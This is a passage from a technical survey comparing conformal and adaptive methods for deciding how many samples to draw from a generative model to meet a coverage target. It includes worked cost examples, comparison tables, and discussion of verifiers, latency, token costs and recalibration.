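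Coverage was just above 90% for both methods. With an average budget of five draws, CASA made two on through-roads and up to eight near junctions. The extra draws found exits that the fixed-count method had missed, which reduced the shared radius from 63 to 44 metres in one split. This roughly halved the area of each circle, so the sets shrank on straight roads too. With ten draws per input, the fixed-count method probably finds most of the exits, so CASA has less room to improve on it.

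The result depended little on how the draws were generated. The reduction at five draws was 30% when a neural network replaced the library of past trips, and 36% when the library contained only trips from before those in the test.

The gain was smaller in a second experiment, on predicting two angles that describe the shape of a protein's backbone. The area of the prediction sets fell by 24% with a budget of three draws, 13% with five and 6% with ten.

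### What carries over to text

The idea of making draws where they gain the most applies to text as well, as in the equal-gain rule behind Conformal Prediction with Query Oracle. If each draw is admissible with probability p, the next draw after b draws raises coverage by

p × (1 - p)^b.

This gain is largest at p = 1/(b + 1), so after four draws, a fifth draw helps most on a prompt with p = 0.2. It helps little on easy prompts, which probably have an admissible answer already, or on nearly hopeless ones. *When Does Reallocating a Sampling Budget Pay?* (Bae, 2026), a paper on route-planning models, cites Bae's companion work on language models, where the value of another attempt also peaks at intermediate difficulty.

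*Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) penalises computation in the same way for reasoning models, choosing the amount that maximises accuracy minus the penalty. It needs only one penalty, because it has a budget but no coverage target.

In *Learning How Hard to Think*, Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) had already tested the principle on text, without a coverage guarantee. They trained a predictor of each prompt's p, then gave each successive draw in a batch's budget to the prompt with the largest predicted gain. On mathematics problems, with average budgets of eight draws or more, this method matched the success rate of a fixed number of draws per prompt while using 25% to 50% fewer draws.

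On programming problems, the same approach did worse than a fixed count at high budgets. Half of the problems had no successful samples, and small prediction errors on these wasted draws. If the predictor gives an impossible problem a p of 0.01, each draw on it seems to gain almost one percentage point. The seventh draw on a problem with p = 0.5 gains only 0.8 points, so the impossible problem gets the draw instead. Giving the same number of draws to all problems with similar predictions fixed this, because it grouped the impossible problems with other very hard ones.

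CASA's radius and volume have no direct equivalent for text. A position 30 metres from the truth may be close enough, but enlarging a radius around "Sydney" can't make it include "Canberra". In the junction example, two draws per taxi could still reach 90% coverage, but only with huge sets. If the two exits were two possible text answers, coverage would stay at 87.5%. The 12% and 37% reductions are therefore in length or area, and don't mean fewer model calls.

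To test short answers, Zheng and Zhu replaced the balls with Su and colleagues' method, which keeps answers that appear often enough among the draws. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that reads images, answered questions about text in photographs. An acceptable answer appeared among 24 draws for about 88% of questions, so they set the target at 80%. At an average of five draws, CASA matched the fixed count's set size with 28% fewer draws. On a second set of questions, which required outside knowledge, its sets were 11% to 15% smaller at average budgets of five to eight draws.

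CASA predicted difficulty from the probabilities and length of one additional answer, generated by always choosing the most likely next word fragment. This answer requires another model call, which the stated budget appears to leave out. A 28% saving at five draws is less than two draws per question, so counting this call would cancel more than half of the saving.

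## What a coverage target costs, method by method

The table compares the fixed-count approach with the five adaptive methods.

| Method | Guarantee | When it sets the number of draws | What that number depends on | Labelled data | If the target is out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed count | Marginal | Before any prompt arrives | Nothing about the prompt | One calibration set | Every set has to allow for any answer |
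| Conformal Language Modeling | High-probability | During sampling | The answers and usually their probabilities | Two parts, one to order the settings and one to test them | Abstains on the whole task |
| SCOPE-Gen | Marginal | During sampling | The answers and usually their quality scores | One part for each stage | Rejects the calibration |
| Generative Prediction Sets (GPS) | Marginal, counting abstentions as covered | Before sampling | The prompt | A training set and a calibration set | Abstains on some prompts |
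| Conformal Prediction with Query Oracle (CPQ) | Marginal, counting "everything else" as covered | During sampling | How often answers repeat | One calibration set, plus prompts without reference answers | Adds "everything else" to some sets |
| CASA | Marginal | Before sampling | The input | Two parts, one to plan the counts and one to calibrate | Numerical sets grow; text behaves as with a fixed count |

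CPQ splits its data into two parts, and the prompts used to tune the stopping threshold need no reference answers because Noorani and colleagues tune it only by counting draws. GPS needs more labels because Shahrokhi and colleagues estimate p for each training prompt from the share of its draws that are admissible, so they have to check every draw, not just those up to the first success.

### Equal coverage or equal gain

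In the earlier population, the model has p = 0.7 on 60% of prompts, p = 0.2 on 30% and p = 0.02 on 10%. With the same number of draws for every prompt, 90% coverage requires 12 draws per prompt. How many draws could a developer save by knowing every prompt's p?

It depends on what the developer does with the knowledge. One option is to give each prompt its own 90% chance of success. By the formula for a known p, that takes 2 draws for an easy prompt, 11 for a medium one and 114 for a hard one, and the mean is

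0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 11 + 0.1 × 114 = 15.9.

This adaptive policy averages 15.9 draws per prompt, more than the fixed count of 12. With 12 draws each, only 22% of the hard prompts get an admissible answer, but higher coverage on the other prompts makes up for this in the average. The adaptive policy uses 11.4 of its 15.9 draws to raise the hard prompts to 90%, which a marginal guarantee doesn't require.

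The other option is to meet the 90% average with as few draws as possible. By the same exchange argument as for CPQ, the policy that does this keeps drawing on each prompt until the next draw would add less coverage than a threshold shared by all prompts. After b draws, the next draw adds p × (1 - p)^b.

For a 90% target, the threshold is about 1.5 percentage points. On an easy prompt, the fourth draw adds 1.9 points and the fifth would add 0.6, which is below the threshold, so sampling stops at 4. Medium prompts get 12 draws and hard ones 15. The mean is 7.5 draws, and coverage is 99% on easy prompts, 93% on medium ones and 26% on hard ones. Coverage on hard prompts is slightly higher than with the fixed count, even though the mean number of draws is lower.

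The next table gives the mean number of draws for each policy.

| Coverage target | Fixed count | Same coverage for every prompt | Lowest possible mean | Draws for easy / medium / hard prompts at the lowest mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12 | 15.9 | 7.5 | 4 / 12 / 15 |
| 95% | 35 | 20.9 | 12.2 | 4 / 16 / 50 |
| 99% | 114 | 31.5 | 23.2 | 6 / 22 / 130 |

Equal coverage takes more draws than a fixed count only at the loosest target. A 99% average requires covering most of the hard prompts, so a fixed count must be large enough for them, and every other prompt gets the same number of draws.

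To reach at least 90% coverage on every type of prompt, a fixed count needs 114 draws per prompt rather than 12. Zheng and Zhu prove the general version of this for numerical outputs that fall into separated clusters. To give every input the same minimum coverage, a fixed count must use as many draws as the hardest input needs, while an adaptive count uses only the average number needed across inputs. Here that average is 15.9, so the adaptive count saves about 98 draws per prompt.

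GPS aims for roughly equal coverage, but avoids the 114 draws by abstaining when the predicted count exceeds its cap. Abstaining allowed it to average 4.5 draws at a nominal 90% in the earlier example. The figures in the table don't count abstentions as covered. Shahrokhi and colleagues point out that GPS is an ordinary regression problem, so existing conformal methods for evening out coverage across groups apply to it without modification.

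CPQ applies the equal-gain rule to the estimated fall in missing mass instead of the gain in coverage. CASA weighs the gain in coverage against the growth of the set. Conformal Language Modeling and SCOPE-Gen instead apply the same confidence threshold to every prompt, so how they divide the draws among prompts depends on the score.

### When difficulty is uncertain

The minimum figures assume that the developer knows p exactly for every prompt, which no real method provides. How much more computation does an imperfect prediction require?

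If a predictor can recognise easy prompts but can't tell medium ones from hard ones, sampling takes only slightly more draws at a 90% target, but many more at higher targets. At 90%, the best policy is to make 4 draws for each easy prompt and 13 for each of the rest, which gives a mean of 7.6 instead of the 7.5 possible if the predictor could tell medium from hard. At 95%, the mean is 17.4 instead of 12.2, and at 99% it is 50.2 instead of 23.2.

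Mistaking hard prompts for easy ones is worse. If half of the hard prompts look exactly like easy ones, the mean is still only 7.6 draws at a 90% target, because the policy can meet that target while missing nearly all of those prompts. But they make up 5% of the population, so a 99% target requires covering most of them. That takes about 85 draws for every prompt that looks easy, which raises the mean to 75.

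Even this assumes that the developer knows how often the predictor is wrong and has used that rate to choose the best counts. Calibrating on a finite number of prompts would add a margin to all these figures, including those for the fixed count.

### Why not check each answer?

If a reliable test is available for new prompts, a system can check each answer as it arrives and stop at the first good one. This takes less computation than the methods above and doesn't require predicting difficulty.

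The sampler makes draw k + 1 only if the first k draws all failed, so the mean number of draws is the sum of the miss rates after 0, 1, 2, ..., K - 1 draws, where K is now the cap. In the three-group population this gives the following means.

| Coverage target | Cap on draws | Mean draws with a test | Lowest mean without a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12 | 3.3 | 7.5 |
| 95% | 35 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
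| 99% | 114 | 6.9 | 23.2 |

Coverage is the same as with the fixed count, because the system gives up on a prompt only when the fixed count would have missed it too. The user receives one answer instead of a set, and the system can identify the prompts it failed on.

The advantage is larger when many prompts are very hard. In the earlier example, where p followed a Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution, a fixed count needed 32, 128 and 3,183 draws for the three targets. If a test stops sampling at the first correct answer, with those counts as caps, the mean number of draws falls to 6.4, 12.8 and 64.

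This works most clearly for programming with a full set of tests, and it also works for formal proofs that a proof checker can verify. A user who has unit tests for a new problem would do better to run them than to ask for a calibrated set. The conformal methods are useful when a user asks for a function without supplying tests.

The experiments on trivia questions, news summaries and X-ray reports used a reference to judge each answer, but a new prompt doesn't come with one.

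A test that is merely good can do real damage, because every additional draw is another chance for a wrong answer to pass. Suppose the test accepts all admissible answers but also 5% of the others. The first accepted answer is then admissible with probability

p / (p + 0.05 × (1 - p)),

which is 98% for the easy prompts, 83% for the medium ones and 29% for the hard ones. Overall that is 87%, so even unlimited sampling can't reach a 90% target. Keeping every draw avoids this problem, but leaves the choice to the user.

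A user who can recognise a good answer could serve as the test, reading each answer as it appears and asking for another if necessary. Under a cap of 12, this takes 3.3 draws and 3.3 readings on average. Preparing all 12 answers in advance takes about nine more draws, and the user still reads 3.3 on average but doesn't have to wait between them.

Adaptive draw counts don't reduce how much the user reads. With 4, 12 and 15 draws, a user who stops at the first good answer reads 3.6 answers on average. With equal coverage, the average is 6.7, mainly because the sets for hard prompts are long.

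### Draws and checks made in advance

Calibration and training also use draws, so an adaptive method reduces the total only if it later saves more draws than it added. Suppose a developer trains a predictor of p on 1,000 prompts with 25 draws each. This takes 25,000 draws in addition to those for calibration, which the fixed count also needs. If the predictor lowered the mean from 12 draws per prompt to 7.5, the savings would offset the training draws after about 5,600 new prompts. With half that saving, it would take about 11,000.

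At a 99% target, the possible saving is 91 draws per prompt and the same investment would pay off after 275 prompts. However, 25 draws are too few to learn which prompts are hard enough to matter at that target. Shahrokhi and colleagues suggest estimating p as

(successes + 1) / (draws + 2),

which can't go below 1/27, or 3.7%, with 25 draws. For a prompt with p = 0.02 the estimate averages 5.6%. At that value, the formula gives 41 draws for a 90% chance of success, when the prompt really needs 114. Telling a p of 0.02 from a p of 0.05 reliably takes hundreds of draws per training prompt.

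The same issue arises in CASA's planning stage. Zheng and Zhu motivate the method partly with climate simulations, citing one in which a single 100-year run took about 25 million processor-hours. Generating a pool of 100 draws for each planning input, as they usually do, would be infeasible with such a simulation. They list the computation needed for the pool among the method's limitations.

Prediction usually takes little compute. GPT-4o mini doesn't expose its internal activations, so Shahrokhi and colleagues ran the prompts through Phi-2, a much smaller model, and used its activations instead. This adds one pass over the prompt and generates no text. CPQ makes additional model calls to compare answers in pairs, which can take more compute.

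Where people have to judge the answers, checking can cost so much that the cost of sampling hardly matters. If a draw costs one cent and an expert's judgement two dollars, calibrating Conformal Language Modeling on 600 prompts, as in the earlier X-ray example, would cost $24,000. If checking stops at the first admissible answer, as in SCOPE-Gen's drawing stage, the three-group population needs about 2,400 judgements, or $4,800. Saving 4.5 draws per prompt saves only 4.5 cents, so it would take about 427,000 new prompts to match the $19,200 saved by the cheaper calibration. Checks by unit tests or exact matching cost almost nothing, so sampling becomes the larger cost.

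### Waiting time

Fixed counts, GPS and CASA can make all their draws at the same time. Conformal Language Modeling, SCOPE-Gen and CPQ, as published, make one draw and then determine whether to make another, so they can take longer even with fewer draws.

A middle option is to draw in small batches. The figures below are for a system with a reliable, instant test, a cap of 12 draws, ten seconds per draw and enough hardware to run each batch in parallel.

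| Draws per batch | Mean draws | Mean wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 33 seconds | 120 seconds |
| 4 | 5.4 | 14 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 12 | 12 | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |

Sampling in batches of four removes most of the delay and still uses fewer than half the draws of a single large batch. A calibrated stopping rule could also use batches, and its guarantee would hold as long as the developer calibrated it with batches of the same size.

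A batch takes as long as its slowest draw. If a reasoning model occasionally takes several times longer than usual on a draw, a batch of 12 is more likely to contain such a draw than a batch of 4, so the time saved by drawing everything at once is smaller than in the table. Waiting time hardly matters for overnight jobs, and a developer can process many prompts in parallel while making each prompt's draws in sequence.

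### Tokens per draw

Providers usually charge by the token (a word or word fragment), with separate rates for the prompt and the answer, so the number of draws is only a rough guide to the bill.

All the draws for a prompt start from the same text, so a server can process that text once and reuse the result. If the prompt has 4,000 tokens, each answer has 500, and writing a token takes five times as much compute as reading one, then one draw takes as much compute as reading 4,000 + 2,500 = 6,500 tokens. Twelve separate draws take as much as reading 78,000 tokens, but twelve draws that share the processing of the prompt take as much as reading 34,000, which is 5.2 times the compute of a single draw. Sharing helps most when a long document comes with a short question, and makes almost no difference when each answer includes 20,000 tokens of reasoning.

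Draws on hard prompts may also be longer, which can cancel much of the saving from an adaptive count. Suppose a draw takes 1,000 tokens on an easy prompt, 4,000 on a medium one and 10,000 on a hard one. Drawing 12 times on every prompt then takes an average of 33,600 tokens per prompt. The policy with the fewest draws, which uses 4 on easy prompts, 12 on medium and 15 on hard, averages 31,800. It uses 37.5% fewer draws but only about 5% fewer tokens.

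A developer who pays for tokens should equalise the gain per token instead of the gain per draw. In this example, the best counts for 90% coverage are 6, 15 and 6 draws, which average 27,600 tokens, 18% fewer than the fixed count uses. The hard prompts now get fewer draws than the medium ones, and only 11% of the hard prompts get an admissible answer.

Stopping a chain of reasoning partway through shortens each draw and can lower p, but it doesn't determine how many draws to make. In *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, Lee, Han and Kim (2026) tested a rule for stopping early on three reasoning models and four sets of mathematics problems. Average accuracy was 72.6% with the full reasoning and 69.0% when the rule could use at most 80% of the tokens.

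Frequent checks within an answer also add computation. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift*, compared two ways to end an answer early, using GPT-4 and two LLaMA-2 models. On grade-school mathematics, running a verifier after every sentence gave correct answers 89% of the time, against 77% for their statistical rule. The verifier method used 118 tokens per accepted answer instead of 84, and added 28% to the computation instead of 12%.

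### After a model change

Recalibrating after each model update adds draws and judgements, and the number added per user prompt depends on how often the model changes. If the provider updates the model every month and users send 10,000 prompts a month, 600 calibration prompts with 20 draws each add 1.2 draws per user prompt. Stopping at the first admissible answer reduces that to about 0.24. Even then, at two dollars per judgement, calibration adds 48 cents per user prompt, four times the cost of making 12 draws at a cent each.

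Recalibrating for a new model is much easier with automatic tests and stored reference answers, since only the sampling has to be repeated. Expert judgements apply to particular texts, so the experts would have to read the new model's answers from scratch.

A smaller audit can show whether recalibration is urgent. Suppose a developer runs the existing rule on 100 fresh labelled prompts after an update and treats 16 or more misses as a warning. If coverage is still 90%, this gives a false warning about 4% of the time. If coverage has fallen to 80%, the audit detects it about 87% of the time. Passing is reasonable evidence that coverage has not collapsed, but it does not restore the formal guarantee.

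Reusing old thresholds can make the trade-off between accuracy and tokens substantially worse. Lee and colleagues found this when they calibrated a method for stopping a chain of reasoning on Qwen3-8B and one set of competition problems, then applied the thresholds to other models and other problems. Their own rule needs no calibration data, but its guarantee covers false alarms in a signal, such as how long the model's provisional answer has stayed the same. It doesn't limit the share of wrong answers, so it can't replace recalibration for a coverage target.

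A developer who changes only the way of scoring answers can reuse the old draws. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* describes a method that returns either one answer or an explicit abstention. According to the paper, making fresh draws for every combination of scorer and threshold would take a prohibitive amount of computation. The method instead makes one batch of draws from the original model and reweights them to estimate the error rate at each threshold. With Conformal Language Modeling, the developer can likewise test a new confidence score on stored draws and labels, as long as the same data weren't used to choose the score.

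### Stopping at the most frequent answer

Some recent stopping rules need no labelled answers, which would avoid most of the work described above. But they serve a different purpose, because they stop once they have identified the answer the model gives most often, whether or not it is right.

*CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, May 2026) needs no labels because the draws themselves show how often the model gives each answer. Before sampling, the user names a candidate answer and chooses an error rate. After each draw, CITE checks two conditions and certifies the candidate once both hold. The evidence that the candidate is more common than its closest rival must be strong enough, and a lower bound on the candidate's probability must exceed an upper bound on the probability of any answer that hasn't appeared yet. If the candidate is not the model's single most frequent answer, the chance that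 CITE ever certifies it is at most the chosen error rate, no matter how long sampling continues or how the user decides when to stop.

The condition on unseen answers prevents very early certification. At a 5% error rate, an answer absent from the first 12 draws could still have a probability of up to 35% under CITE's bound, so a candidate can be certified at that point only if its own lower bound is above 35%.

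The number of draws CITE needs depends mostly on how far the candidate answer is ahead. When the lead is small, halving it roughly quadruples the number of draws. For Qwen3-30B on emergency-room questions, where the answers were concentrated, CITE certified at least 98% of the targets after about 12 draws on average. In a simulation designed to resemble typical model outputs, it certified 93% within 512 draws and took 234 on average. The user has to name the candidate before looking at the draws. Ota and colleagues say that choosing the leading answer afterwards would require a correction, and leave open how much it would slow the method down.

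Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, use the same model's attempts at similar problems to stop sampling sooner. From these attempts they estimate how probable the most common answer typically is, how probable the second most common is, and so on, without needing to know which answers were correct. After each new draw, they calculate the probability that the leading answer so far is truly the model's most common one, and stop when that probability reaches a chosen level.

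With only two possible answers, the rule is to stop when the leader is ahead by

ceil(log((1 - delta)/delta) / log(q/(1 - q)))

draws, where q is the probability of the more common answer and delta is the tolerated chance of picking the other one. For delta = 0.05, the required lead is 4 if q = 0.7 and 8 if q = 0.6. On average that takes about 9 and 37 draws respectively, so the rule depends heavily on having learned the right q. With many possible answers, the exact calculation quickly becomes impractical. Huang and colleagues show that it is enough to count the two most common answers and lump the rest together. As delta approaches zero, this needs asymptotically as few draws as the exact calculation.

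Neither rule gives a coverage guarantee. Ota and colleagues point out that the most frequent answer is not necessarily the correct one. In Bay and Yearick's mathematics experiment, even a rule that always identified the most frequent answer would have given only 45% coverage.

If each prompt in the three-group population has only one admissible answer, that answer is certainly the most frequent one on the easy prompts. On the medium prompts, with p = 0.2, it is the most frequent only if no single wrong answer reaches 20%. On the hard prompts, a wrong answer with a probability of only 3% is more frequent than the admissible one. Returning the most frequent answer would probably cover between 60% and 90% of this population, and no number of further draws would change that.
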